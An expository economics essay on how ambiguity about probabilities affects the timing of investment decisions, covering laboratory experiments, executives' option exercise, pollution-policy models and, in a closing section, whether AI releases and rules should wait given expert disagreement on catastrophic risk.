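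In the Risk treatment, the two rates are 4 and 11 per cent, still equally likely. The average is still 7.5 per cent, but survival is now stronger evidence of the low rate. After 20 seconds, the expected rate is 5.4 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent in the Benchmark treatment. The threshold rises to €30.53.

In the Ambiguity treatment, the rates are again 5 and 10 per cent, but subjects aren't told how likely each one is. Someone who applies the maxmin rule to every probability from 0 to 1 will plan for a rate of 10 per cent. She gives the 5 per cent rate a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise, so survival doesn't make her more optimistic. She should therefore invest at €14.29, after about 13 seconds. The payoff from investing is known, so ambiguity affects only the value of waiting.

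The subjects were students at Tilburg University, 18 each in the Benchmark and Risk treatments and 19 in the Ambiguity treatment. Each played 20 practice rounds with known expiry rates and then 30 rounds of the game, and received payment for one round chosen at random. The computer picked each rate half the time in every treatment, but only subjects in the Benchmark and Risk treatments knew this.

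### Rounds that ended too soon

In about half the rounds, the opportunity vanished before the subject invested. If it vanished when the project was worth €15, her threshold was above €15 by an unknown amount. Leaving out such rounds would bias the average threshold downwards, because patient subjects lose more opportunities.

Della Seta and colleagues corrected for this with the product-limit estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each project value, it computes the share of rounds still running in which the subject doesn't invest. It then multiplies the shares up to a given value to estimate the proportion of subjects who would wait beyond it. Suppose subjects invest at €12 in two of ten rounds, three more opportunities vanish at €14, and a subject invests at €15 in one of the remaining five. The estimated proportion who would wait beyond €15 is 0.8 × 0.8, or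 64 per cent. Leaving out the three rounds that ended early would give four out of seven, or 57 per cent. The method works here because the computer chose the expiry times at random, regardless of how patient a subject was.

The next table compares the predicted thresholds of project value with the corrected averages across subjects. It includes a fourth treatment, Mild Ambiguity, in which 21 subjects heard that the probability of the high rate was between 20 and 80 per cent.

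| Treatment | Predicted, risk-neutral | Predicted, risk-averse | Estimated average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 19.3 | 13.6 | 13.61 | 0.42 |
| Risk | 30.5 | 14.2 | 15.48 | 0.53 |
| Mild Ambiguity | 15.7 | 12.6 | 13.83 | 0.29 |
| Ambiguity | 14.3 | 12.2 | 15.14 | 0.39 |

The risk-averse predictions assume that the utility of a payoff is the payoff raised to the power 0.6, a degree of risk aversion that Della Seta and colleagues consider realistic. Their own predictions for the Benchmark and Risk treatments, 13.94 and 15.68, are higher than the table's because they adjust the project's growth rate for risk aversion even when calculating how fast a subject learns. The table uses the true growth rate for that calculation because learning depends on how much time has passed.

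Risk made subjects wait longer, as the theory predicts. Ambiguity had almost as large an effect in the same direction, although the theory predicts that an ambiguity-averse person would invest sooner. Both differences from the Benchmark treatment are statistically significant (p = 0.004 for risk and 0.007 for ambiguity). Subjects also waited longer in both treatments in the averages that aren't corrected for lost opportunities, so the correction doesn't explain the result.

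Mild ambiguity had little effect on the average threshold, which was 0.2 higher than in the Benchmark treatment, with a standard error of about 0.5. The risk-averse model predicts a fall of 0.9. This is evidence against the predicted fall, but it doesn't show that mild ambiguity delays investment.

### Did the subjects like ambiguity?

Della Seta and colleagues conclude that their results reject ambiguity aversion in this kind of decision. They point out that the aversion is weaker or absent in some other settings. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that people would pay less for an ambiguous bet than for one with known odds if they saw both bets, but not if they saw only one. In the experiment by Della Seta and colleagues, each subject took part in only one treatment, so those in the Ambiguity treatment never saw a version with known odds.

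Ambiguity might also change how people learn. Someone with only a vague prior might rely less on it and more on what she sees. In this game, she sees that the opportunity has survived, which is good news, so overreacting to it would make her wait longer even if she disliked ambiguity. But a subject with the assumed risk aversion who started from even odds would have to treat survival as almost four times as informative as it is to reach the average threshold of €15.14.

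The subjects may also have been optimistic. Someone with a single prior that gave the low rate an 88 per cent chance would also wait until €15.14. The 30 rounds could have corrected such a belief, and Della Seta and colleagues find no significant difference between early and late rounds. This doesn't rule out optimism, because each round gives only weak evidence about which rate the computer picked.

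Ellsberg ruled out both optimism and pessimism by letting people bet on either colour. The same method could work here if a computer picked the expiry rate by drawing a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black, with red standing for the low rate in some rounds and black in others. If a subject waited longer than in the Benchmark treatment whichever colour meant the low rate, she would have to like ambiguity or learn differently when the odds are vague. If she invested sooner in both cases, optimism and pessimism couldn't explain it.

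### Profits and offers from unknown distributions

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Viefers (2012) tested the other case in the theory, where investing exposes people to whatever an uncertain process does next. Subjects held an option on the sum of all future values of a random walk. Those who faced an ambiguous random walk required a higher current profit and invested later than those who knew its odds, as Nishimura and Ozaki predict for the patent. In *When It's Worth the Wait*, a summary for the public, Viefers (2013) concluded that people respond cautiously even to slight uncertainty.

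Viefers designed the experiment to distinguish the maxmin rule from expected utility with a single prior, and reports that the subjects' behaviour doesn't fit a single prior. This finding is better evidence of ambiguity aversion than a delay alone would be. But the subjects may also have delayed simply because they avoid anything unfamiliar, whether or not they had thought about the value of waiting.

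An experiment on job search can separate these motives, because there the option with unfamiliar odds is to keep searching. In *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Ambiguity*, Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki (2015) asked 44 students at Osaka University to search for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the computer offered between 1 and 3,000 points, and the student could either accept the offer and end the search or reject it for good. In some games, students knew that every number of points was equally likely. In others, they were told only the range and that the distribution might change from round to round, which was meant to stop them from learning it. The computer used the same distribution in both kinds of game.

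In the experiment by Asano and colleagues, a risk-neutral person who knew the distribution would search for 8.1 rounds on average. The students searched for 6.8 rounds when they knew it and 5.6 when they didn't. The gap shrank from 1.2 rounds to 0.8 (p = 0.06) after allowing for differences between students and for the points won in the previous game.

A student might have stopped earlier because she became willing to accept less or because she happened to get better offers. To tell these apart, Asano and colleagues also had each student play games in which she stated in advance the lowest offer she would accept in each of the 20 rounds. This also gives thresholds for late rounds, which few students reach in an ordinary search. Across all students, the average threshold was almost the same with ambiguity (2,180 points) as without it (2,179).

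The predicted effect appears only among students whose stated thresholds agreed with every choice they made in the ordinary games. Sixteen students met this standard when the distribution was known, with an average threshold of 2,185, and 20 met it when the distribution was unknown, with an average of 2,020. Some students met it in only one of the two conditions, so part of this gap could come from comparing different people. When Asano and colleagues compared each student's own thresholds in the two conditions, the gap fell to 54 points, or about 2.5 per cent.

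Asano and colleagues treat these observations as limited but reliable. Leaving out students who misunderstood the task makes sense, but consistency is also related to how long a student searches, because someone who accepts an early offer makes fewer choices that could contradict her stated thresholds. The comparison of each student with herself also includes at most 16 people.

The effect seems too small for subjects who follow the maxmin rule and treat every distribution as plausible. Such subjects would expect only the lowest offers in future and would accept almost anything in the first round. An epsilon-contamination with an ε of about 0.1 would produce a fall of 54 points in a risk-neutral person. The students either assumed that the unknown distribution was close to the known one or gave much less weight to the worst case than the maxmin rule does.

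### When executives exercise stock options

Outside the laboratory, the most direct evidence comes from company executives. Many hold stock options, which are call options on their company's shares. An executive usually can't sell the options, but she can exercise them and sell the shares for a known sum. The theory therefore predicts that risk will make her hold her options longer and ambiguity will make her exercise them sooner.

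Izhakian and Yermack (2014), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, found both effects. Their data cover 63,244 option grants to 19,192 employees of 3,006 companies from 1996 to 2013. They recorded the share of each grant that the employee exercised in each month when exercising would have been profitable, which gives 2.14 million observations.

The prediction comes from a rule that Izhakian developed, not the maxmin rule. Suppose a share worth $1 will either rise or fall by 10 cents. At even odds, an option to buy it for $1 is worth 5 cents to a risk-neutral holder. If the chance of a rise is uncertain but averages one half, an ambiguity-averse holder weights it at less than one half, so the option is worth less to her. The reduction in weight grows with the variance of that chance.

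To estimate this variance, Izhakian and Yermack measure how much the probability of a loss changes from day to day. For each trading day, they calculate the mean and variance of the share's five-minute returns. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, they then calculate the probability of a return below the riskless interest rate. Their measure of ambiguity for the month is based on the standard deviation of these daily probabilities. If the probability were 0.5 every day, ambiguity would be zero, however much the price moved. They forecast each month's ambiguity and volatility from past values. The two forecasts are only weakly correlated (0.19), which lets them estimate the effect of each separately.

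In an average month, employees exercised 2.54 per cent of the options they could have exercised. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected volatility lowers this share by 0.18 percentage points, and the same increase in expected ambiguity raises it by 0.07 percentage points. If an employee had a 2.54 per cent chance of exercising an option each month, she would hold it for about 39 months on average. The increase in volatility would add about three months, and the increase in ambiguity would subtract about one.

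The effect of ambiguity has the same sign in every version of the analysis, including one limited to chief executives. But it shrinks by about two thirds when Izhakian and Yermack use the forecast from one month earlier. The effect of volatility is less stable. It almost vanishes when they control for differences between years but not between people or companies, and it returns when they control for all three.

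Earlier studies also disagreed about volatility. Of the six that Izhakian and Yermack review, only one clearly found that volatility delays option exercise. *Do Stock Options Overcome Managerial Risk Aversion?* (2017) later found the same effect, especially for company-specific volatility. The paper suggests that executives think they can predict or influence events at their own company better than those in the whole market. If so, an executive may feel sure of the odds when outside investors do not.

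This is a problem for any measure of ambiguity that comes from share prices. The daily probabilities describe trading, while the decision to exercise depends on what the executive knows. The probabilities could also vary without any ambiguity. Each comes from at most 78 returns, so even if the true odds never changed, the estimated chance of a loss over five minutes would vary by about 4.5 percentage points from day to day. And if the true odds did change, but in a way that executives understood, the variation would be risk rather than ambiguity.

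The results could also reflect events inside a company, such as a takeover bid or a change of management, that unsettle trading and give executives a reason to cash in their options. Izhakian and Yermack control for permanent differences between people and companies and for differences between years, but not for such events. They also leave out grants that employees never exercised, which removes some of the people who waited longest. They count every exercise, whether or not the employee then sold the shares, though an employee who kept the shares would still face the same ambiguity about the company's future.

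The result agrees with the theory for lump sums, and the people studied had large amounts at stake. But the effect is small, and the study shows an association between unsettled trading and early exercise. Such an association is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only what people know.

### Less investment or later investment?

Akbari et al. (2023) found that people invested 11 per cent less when the odds of an unrelated uncertainty were unknown than when they were known. They suggest that financial stress can act as this kind of background uncertainty and keep people from making profitable investments. *The Impact of Ambiguity on Managerial Investment and Cash Holdings* (Neamtiu, Shroff, White and Williams, 2014) examines how ambiguity affects investment by companies.

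A company that invests less this year may be postponing a factory, cancelling it or building a smaller one, so a fall in investment alone doesn't show delay. The distinction matters less when a company adds capacity bit by bit, as in Ferrari and colleagues' model, because holding less capacity then means waiting for better conditions before buying each unit. To test timing for a single large project, researchers need the date the company committed to it and a measure of the profits it expected at the time.

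### What the timing of a decision can reveal

Riedel's theorem implies that the timing of a single decision can't distinguish ambiguity aversion from pessimism. For example, the students in Asano and colleagues' experiment may have lowered their demands only because they expected worse offers from an unknown distribution. Such pessimism would also make people wait longer to buy a flow of profit.

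Della Seta and colleagues' prediction assumes that subjects dislike ambiguity, consider a wide range of probabilities and learn by Bayes' rule. If subjects wait longer than predicted, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but we can't tell which from the delay alone. The delay may still be consistent with the account of timing itself, which predicts that people who like ambiguity will wait longer for a lump sum.

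Measuring each person's attitude to ambiguity in a separate task would help. *Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment* did this for a game in which people could try new options or keep using one they already knew. Their attitudes to ambiguity predicted their choices in the game, but their attitudes to risk did not. If the theory of timing is right, people who show more ambiguity aversion in such a task should invest sooner when the payoff is a lump sum and later when it is a flow of profit.

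A separate task used to measure ambiguity attitudes may need to resemble the investment. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Ambiguity Aversion Affects Investment Choices* describes a 2018 survey of about 300 investors and 230 non-investors in the Netherlands that measured these attitudes separately for a familiar company's shares, a local share index, a foreign one and Bitcoin. If a person's attitude differs between such assets, her choice between two urns may poorly predict when she would invest in her own industry.

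Testing the contrast between lump sums and flows requires an experiment that offers both to the same subjects. Viefers's results fit the prediction for flows, and Asano and colleagues' results weakly fit the prediction for lump sums, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly. In a combined experiment, the same ambiguous process could determine the project's value in both cases, and the subject would receive either the project's value when she invests or all its later profits. If she hurried in one case and waited in the other, general caution about unfamiliar odds couldn't easily explain the difference.

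## What do the models say about environmental policy?

A government that limits pollution makes something like an irreversible investment. Power stations that install scrubbers to clean their smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. These sunk costs are a reason for the government to wait, as they would be for a firm. But waiting is also irreversible, because carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the atmosphere for hundreds of years and some of the damage may be permanent. Asano (2005), in *Irreversibilities and the Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy under Knightian Uncertainty*, describes the damage that early action avoids as a sunk benefit, which is a reason to act sooner.

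When the probabilities are known, more risk favours waiting. In Pindyck's (2000) model, a government waits for higher damage before acting if the future cost of pollution is more volatile. The precautionary principle seems to favour acting sooner. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This is a modest claim about timing, since it rules out only one reason for delay. Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas (2011), in *Pollution Control with Uncertain Stock Dynamics*, examine a stronger maxim, that greater uncertainty calls for more aggressive prevention. Asano (2008), in *Precautionary Principle and the Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy under Ambiguity*, argues that ambiguity aversion gives the principle the economic foundation it lacked.

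### When to stop emitting

In Asano's model, emissions add e units a year to a stock M of a pollutant, which decays at a rate δ. Each unit of the stock does damage worth X a year, so total yearly damage is XM. The government observes the current X but doesn't know its future values, because population growth could raise X and new technology could lower it. X follows a geometric Brownian motion with drift μ and volatility σ. At any time the government can pay a known cost I to end emissions for ever.

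Suppose the government plans for X to grow at a rate m. A unit of pollution added today will then do damage with a present value of X / (ρ + δ − m), where ρ is the discount rate. Ending emissions prevents e such units a year from now on, which is worth

G = eX / [(ρ − m)(ρ + δ − m)].

The pollution already in the air does the same damage whether or not the government acts, so M doesn't affect the timing. (It would if damage rose more than in proportion to the stock, as it does for most pollutants.) The problem is now the patent problem with G as the project value. The government should act when G reaches αI / (α − 1), where α comes from the benchmark formula with m in place of μ. The threshold of damage, meaning the value of X at which acting becomes optimal, is therefore

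X* = (ρ + ½σ²α)(ρ + δ − m)I / e.

Without ambiguity, m is μ. Under kappa-ignorance, where the drift may differ from μ by up to κσ, the worst case is m = μ + κσ, because faster growth in damage hurts the government both before it acts and afterwards, while the remaining stock is still decaying. For the patent, the worst case was μ − κσ, because slow profit growth hurts the firm.

The table uses ρ = 0.10, μ = 0, δ = 0.2, I = 10 and e = 0.2.

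| | Damage prevented, per unit of X | Required ratio of damage prevented to cost | Threshold of damage, X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2, κ = 0 | 6.7 | 1.56 | 2.34 |
| σ = 0.3, κ = 0 | 6.7 | 1.93 | 2.90 |
| σ = 0.2, κ = 0.1 | 8.9 | 1.81 | 2.03 |
| σ = 0.2, κ = 0.25 | 16.0 | 2.64 | 1.65 |

More risk delays the policy, but more ambiguity leads the government to adopt it sooner. Ambiguity had the opposite effects in the patent case, where it lowered the project value at which the firm would invest but raised the profit it needed. In the policy case, ambiguity makes the government require more prevented damage for each dollar of cost, because it expects the benefit to grow if it waits. But ambiguity also raises the value the government places on prevention, by enough that it acts at a lower level of damage.

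In Asano's model, more ambiguity always lowers the threshold X*, because it lowers α and raises m, which shrinks both brackets in the formula for X*. Asano proves this only under a condition on the parameters, which he shows is always met if the pollutant never decays, but the condition holds in every case. Preventing damage through the policy is also worth more under ambiguity. Asano writes that ambiguity lowers the value of adopting the policy, but by that value he means the negative of the cost of the damage that remains after adoption.

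*Dark Clouds or Silver Linings* (Chen, Funke and Glanemann, 2011) also finds that ambiguity about climate damage makes policymakers more reluctant to wait. Neither model implies that a government should always act immediately. In the example above, the threshold stays above 1.2 for every κ the model allows.

### All the damage, or only what the policy prevents?

Asano's result depends on which damage the government counts. In his model, the government counts all future damage, including damage it can't prevent. A cost-benefit analysis usually counts only the damage a policy prevents, minus the policy's cost. With a single prior, both methods recommend the same date for the policy, because they differ by an amount the government's decision can't change.

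Under the maxmin rule, the models can imply very different dates for adopting a policy. If the government counts only prevented damage, its worst case is that damage grows slowly, because the policy would then achieve little. With a κ of 0.25, it plans for damage to shrink by 5 per cent a year, and the level of damage at which it acts rises from 2.34 to 3.36 instead of falling to 1.65. Ambiguity therefore delays the policy, as it does the patent.

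Fire insurance has the same feature. A policy judged on its own does worst if the house never burns down, but people buy it because it pays out in the worst case for the policy and the house together. A government that answers for everyone who suffers from pollution has good reason to count all the damage. A company that earns credits for each tonne it doesn't emit is closer to the patent holder, and ambiguity about the value of those credits could make it wait.

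### Doubts about the policy itself

In Asano's model, the government is certain of its policy's cost and effectiveness. Doubt about either would raise the threshold of damage at which it acts, whereas doubt about the damage lowers it. The threshold is proportional to the cost, I, so if the cost might turn out to be 41 per cent above the estimate, the threshold returns from 1.65 to 2.34. The same happens if the policy might cut emissions by only 71 per cent instead of ending them. Moderate doubt about the policy can therefore cancel the effect of considerable doubt about the damage.

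A climate-economy model by Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang has the same opposing effects, though it concerns how much to cut emissions, not when. According to *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a summary by the journal's publisher, KeAi, the best policy without ambiguity cuts emissions by 51.5 per cent. Aversion to ambiguity raises the cut to 56.9 per cent when the ambiguity is about how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and to 54.1 per cent when it is about economic damage. It lowers the cut to 48.8 per cent when the ambiguity is about the cost of cutting emissions.

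However, doubt about whether a policy will work doesn't always discourage it. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) model a planner who chooses emissions and spending on green research in every period. Research adds to a stock of knowledge, which raises the chance of a breakthrough that ends emissions. They model the planner's ambiguity aversion as robust control. The next table gives the share of output that the planner initially spends on research.

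| What the planner doubts | Lower aversion | Higher aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Economic damage only | 0.67% | 0.71% |
| Success of research only | 1.23% | 2.23% |
| Everything in the model | 1.44% | 3.34% |

The planner spends more on research while becoming more pessimistic about its success. Under the reference probabilities, there is a 60 per cent chance that a breakthrough comes before the planner learns how severe the damage from high temperatures will be. Under the planner's worst-case probabilities, the chance is 47 per cent with lower ambiguity aversion and 22 per cent with higher aversion.

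Barnett and colleagues find that pessimism affects the case for research in two opposing ways. It makes research look less productive, but it also makes life without a breakthrough look worse, so success matters more. A simpler example shows how the balance can shift. Suppose a breakthrough would be worth 1 a year for ever, the discount rate is 1 per cent, and society has one unit of knowledge, which produces a breakthrough with a probability of q a year. A small, lasting addition to knowledge is then worth q / (0.01 + q)² per unit. This is 16 if q is 4 per cent, 25 if q is 1 per cent and about 8 if q is 0.1 per cent. Adding to knowledge gains little when breakthroughs come easily, because existing knowledge will probably produce one soon, and it is nearly useless when they hardly ever come. Barnett and colleagues likewise find that research spending falls again when aversion is extreme.

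Their planner also expects news about damage, which gives a reason to wait. Without ambiguity aversion, median research spending is 1.6 per cent of output just before the news and 2.2 per cent just after. With higher aversion, it is 5.9 per cent before and 5.4 per cent after, so the planner no longer holds research back until the news arrives. Higher aversion lowers initial emissions by only 9 per cent, and the planner still cuts them by a further 10 to 12 per cent after the news. In this model, ambiguity supports early research much more strongly than early cuts in emissions.

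### Learning whether damage is growing

A government could also treat the trend in damage as fixed but unknown, and learn about it over time. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, study a planner with a single prior who faces almost the same decision as Asano's government. Damage per unit of pollution tends either to grow or to shrink, at the same rate in either case. The planner starts with a probability that the trend is upward and updates it by Bayes' rule while observing the damage.

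The planner adopts the policy when X reaches a threshold, which falls as the planner becomes more convinced that damage is growing. The numerical example uses the same discount rate, volatility, decay rate, emissions and cost as the table for Asano's model, with possible trends of plus and minus 5 per cent a year. The damage threshold is then close to 3.36 for a planner almost sure that damage is shrinking, and close to 1.65 for one almost sure that it is growing. Asano's government with a κ of 0.25 considers the same two extreme trends and uses 1.65 from the start, so it never acts later than the planner who learns, whatever that planner believed at first.

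The planner learns slowly. If damage is growing at 5 per cent a year, a planner who starts from even odds needs about 18 years to have a 50 per cent chance of being 90 per cent sure of it. The planner also requires more certainty as time passes. If the planner's belief is the same after ten years, X must have fallen by 18 per cent, so the policy would prevent less damage and the planner must be more certain to adopt it. This is a simpler explanation than that of Basei and colleagues, who interpret the rise as a growing reluctance to rush.

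Basei and colleagues find that, on average, more volatility delays adoption, as in the standard theory, while a wider gap between the two possible trends brings it forward. The second result resembles the effect of ambiguity, but this planner isn't averse to ambiguity. As with the patent's profits, compounding makes the bad trend add more damage than the good trend removes. If the two trends are equally likely, ending emissions prevents damage worth 9.9 per unit of X, compared with 6.7 for a planner sure that damage won't grow or shrink. But these average adoption times cover only cases in which the planner eventually adopts the policy, and a wider gap between the trends also makes it more likely that the planner never does.

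An argument for early action can thus rest on expected damage alone, without ambiguity aversion. The maxmin rule also prevents the possibility of a favorable trend from offsetting the possibility of a bad one. Kappa-ignorance rules out learning about the trend, so this never changes. Decades of shrinking damage would postpone the policy only by lowering X.

### Who chooses the priors?

All these results depend on what the set of priors contains. A government will act early if it considers a wide range of damage and a single estimate of cost, and wait if it does the reverse. Opponents in a dispute over climate policy could therefore both apply the maxmin rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

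Heal and Millner (2015) point out that there are too few opportunities to test climate models for the choice among them to be entirely objective. They add that models of long-run economic growth and technological change, which matter just as much for policy, have weaker predictive records. The degree of ambiguity aversion is also open to dispute. Barnett and colleagues report results for several levels rather than recommending one, because they think researchers shouldn't impose that choice on society.

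The mathematics also restricts the set, because Asano has to assume that damage grows more slowly than the discount rate even in the worst case. Otherwise its present value would be infinite. The example allows any κ below 0.5 at a discount rate of 10 per cent, but at 2 per cent κ would have to be below 0.1, a level that implies the government has more than a century of data on damage. The model therefore allows the least ambiguity when the discount rate is low, which is also when distant damage matters most.

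### Policies that a government can undo

Asano assumes that the policy lasts for ever, and defends this by saying that a government can't easily abolish a carbon tax once it exists. Australia did abolish one in 2014, two years after introducing it. If a government could recover the whole cost I whenever it cancelled the policy, it would have no reason to wait for a margin above cost. It would act as soon as the damage prevented by a year without emissions covered a year's interest on I, which happens when X reaches

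ρI(ρ + δ − m) / e.

In the example, this is 1.5 without ambiguity and 1.25 with κ = 0.25. A government with no ambiguity aversion and a fully reversible policy would therefore act sooner than a strongly ambiguity-averse government with a permanent policy, which waits until X is 1.65. Real policies fall between fully reversible and permanent. A parliament can repeal a tax, but companies can't recover what they spent on cleaner equipment because of it.

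Precaution can also mean deliberately giving up flexibility. *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* defines the precautionary principle as a cap on the use of a risky technology that can't be changed for a set period. The cap limits the damage if the technology proves catastrophic, but it also creates a sunk cost, because the government can't relax it when good news arrives. The longer the period, the more the cap resembles Asano's permanent policy, and the stronger the case for waiting before imposing it.

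## Should decisions about AI wait when its risks lack precise probabilities?

A company about to release a powerful AI system can usually test it for longer, and a government can put off a new rule for another year. Neither has an agreed probability of severe harm to work with, because experts disagree too much. Whether the lack of one is a reason to wait depends on what people would be exposed to in the meantime.

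### How far experts disagree

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares this with an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists who are much further apart. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

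Typical answers in surveys are lower than Hubinger's, but they vary with the question. Experts surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Their median estimate of the chance of this happening by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The mean was 16.2 per cent, because some researchers gave very high figures.

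Experts also differ about which AI risks worry them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns from 24 kinds of risk. Only 27 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

### When disagreement is ambiguity

Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study of 272 experts, reports that they put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10 per cent for each of 18 kinds of risk. But a financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these figures are compatible with a much lower chance of extinction. The 2 and 10 per cent in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey don't conflict either, since they assume different rates of AI progress. Someone who accepted both figures,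 and thought slow and rapid progress were equally likely and the only possibilities, would put the overall chance at 6 per cent.

Unequal knowledge also explains some of the disagreement among AI experts. Field finds that many of them are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Reading and discussion could remove some of their disagreement.

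Disagreement among experts creates ambiguity only for a decision-maker who can't say how much weight each expert deserves. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that a group of concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. A government that trusted both groups equally could use the average, about 10 per cent, and would then face an ordinary risk. But the weights are hard to justify, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to score the two groups. A single expert's figure can also stand for a range. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

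Under the maxmin rule, a company that included Yampolskiy's 99 per cent in its set of priors would hardly ever release anything. The set should therefore contain only probabilities consistent with the evidence, which may span a narrower range than experts have stated in public.

### What each decision makes irreversible

A company that releases an AI model can cut off access if it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't take back the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once it has published them. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models already in use, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. Cutting off access doesn't undo harm already done, and users may have come to depend on the system. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of schools that can't give up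 language models even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them. Delaying a release allows more tests, which can reveal dangerous abilities but are less likely to reveal harms that come from wide use.

Delaying a costly rule, such as compulsory testing, means letting AI releases continue without it. Compliance costs can't be recovered if the government later repeals the rule, and the rule may prevent some research. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. Waiting would show which harms occur in practice, but some of them may be permanent, as with pollution, so doubt about harm is a reason to adopt the rule sooner as well as to delay releases.

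A government can end a pause in AI development, but it can't reverse deaths that faster medical progress would have prevented. Continuing development is also irreversible, because people can't unlearn how to build a dangerous system. During a pause, researchers could study existing systems and governments could prepare, but nobody could test the systems that the pause kept from being built. A pause might therefore reveal less about future systems than an equally long delay between building a system and releasing it.

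### An illustration: release now or test first

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer that counts all of society's gains and losses can release a system now, which gains 100 if the system is safe and loses 900 if it is harmful. Or it can wait for a test that reveals which is true. A safe system then gains only 60, because its benefits come later, and the developer never releases a harmful one. While it waits, the developer may also lose the opportunity, perhaps because a rival takes the market. If p is the probability of harm and q is the probability of losing the opportunity, the two plans are worth

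release now: 100(1 − p) − 900p,

wait: 60(1 − p)(1 − q).

| What the developer knows | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 and q = 0.1 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| p from 0.01 to 0.09, q = 0.1 | 10.0 | 49.1 |
| p = 0.05, q from 0 to 0.2 | 50.0 | 45.6 |
| p from 0.01 to 0.09, q from 0 to 0.2 | 10.0 | 43.7 |

When the developer knows the odds, the two plans are almost equal in value. The ambiguous cases use the maxmin rule, and the worst case for both plans is the highest p (the probability of harm) and the highest q (the probability of losing the opportunity). Each extra percentage point of p lowers the value of releasing by 10 but the value of waiting by only about half a point, so ambiguity about harm strongly favours waiting. Ambiguity about losing the opportunity affects only the plan to wait, so it favours release. Both results follow Miao and Wang's rule that whether ambiguity favours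 acting or waiting depends on which payoff it reduces more. When both probabilities are ambiguous, ambiguity about harm has the larger effect. If p could be as high as 0.09, waiting is still worth more unless q could exceed 0.82.

Waiting is better only because the developer learns from the test. Without that information, the delayed release is worth 10.8 at p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, compared with 50 from releasing now. If p could be 0.09, the delayed release would lose money in the worst case, so the developer would cancel the release and get nothing, compared with 10 from releasing now.

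The test needn't be perfect to make waiting worthwhile. If it passes every safe system, it has to catch about 97 per cent of harmful ones when the odds are known, but only 46 per cent when p could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09.

A company that bears only part of the harm may release anyway. If it would lose 90 instead of 900, releasing now is worth 82.9 to it even when p is 0.09. It would wait only if p could exceed about 0.34. Companies' ambiguity aversion is therefore a poor substitute for regulation.

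### When a rival may release first

So far, a developer that loses the opportunity has lost only the gain it hoped for. Suppose instead that a careless rival would then release its own system, with a 30 per cent chance of causing the same loss of 900. This expected loss of 270 makes waiting worth 270q less. With known odds, waiting is now worth 24.3, compared with 50 for releasing now. With both p and q ambiguous, waiting is worth −10.3, compared with 10 for releasing now. The possibility of a careless rival has therefore reversed the decision, and releasing now is better. When both are ambiguous, waiting would still be better if the rival's system had less than a 19 per cent chance of causing the loss.

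This argument assumes that releasing first would stop the rival from releasing its system. If the rival would release it anyway, both plans include the expected loss, and waiting is again better by 33.7. A developer that fears a careless rival therefore needs to consider whether it can prevent the rival's release, as well as how dangerous that release would be.

A rule that made everyone wait for a test would remove the danger. It would be worth 57 with known odds, 7 more than releasing now, and 54.6 with p and q ambiguous, 44.6 more than releasing now. Ambiguity can thus greatly increase a binding rule's advantage over releasing now, even where it gives a single developer reason to hurry. A rule that might fail would still be worth having, as long as the chance of a careless release despite it could not exceed about 14 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation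 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly argues that halting the race requires coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists who have modelled the timing of AI mostly use a single prior for the chance of harm. They disagree more about how society learns whether AI is harmful.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about a new technology's risk simply as time passes. Each sector can switch to the new technology, which grows faster than the old one, but a disaster may show that it is harmful. Some sectors would then be unable to switch back. Let μ be the current probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ).

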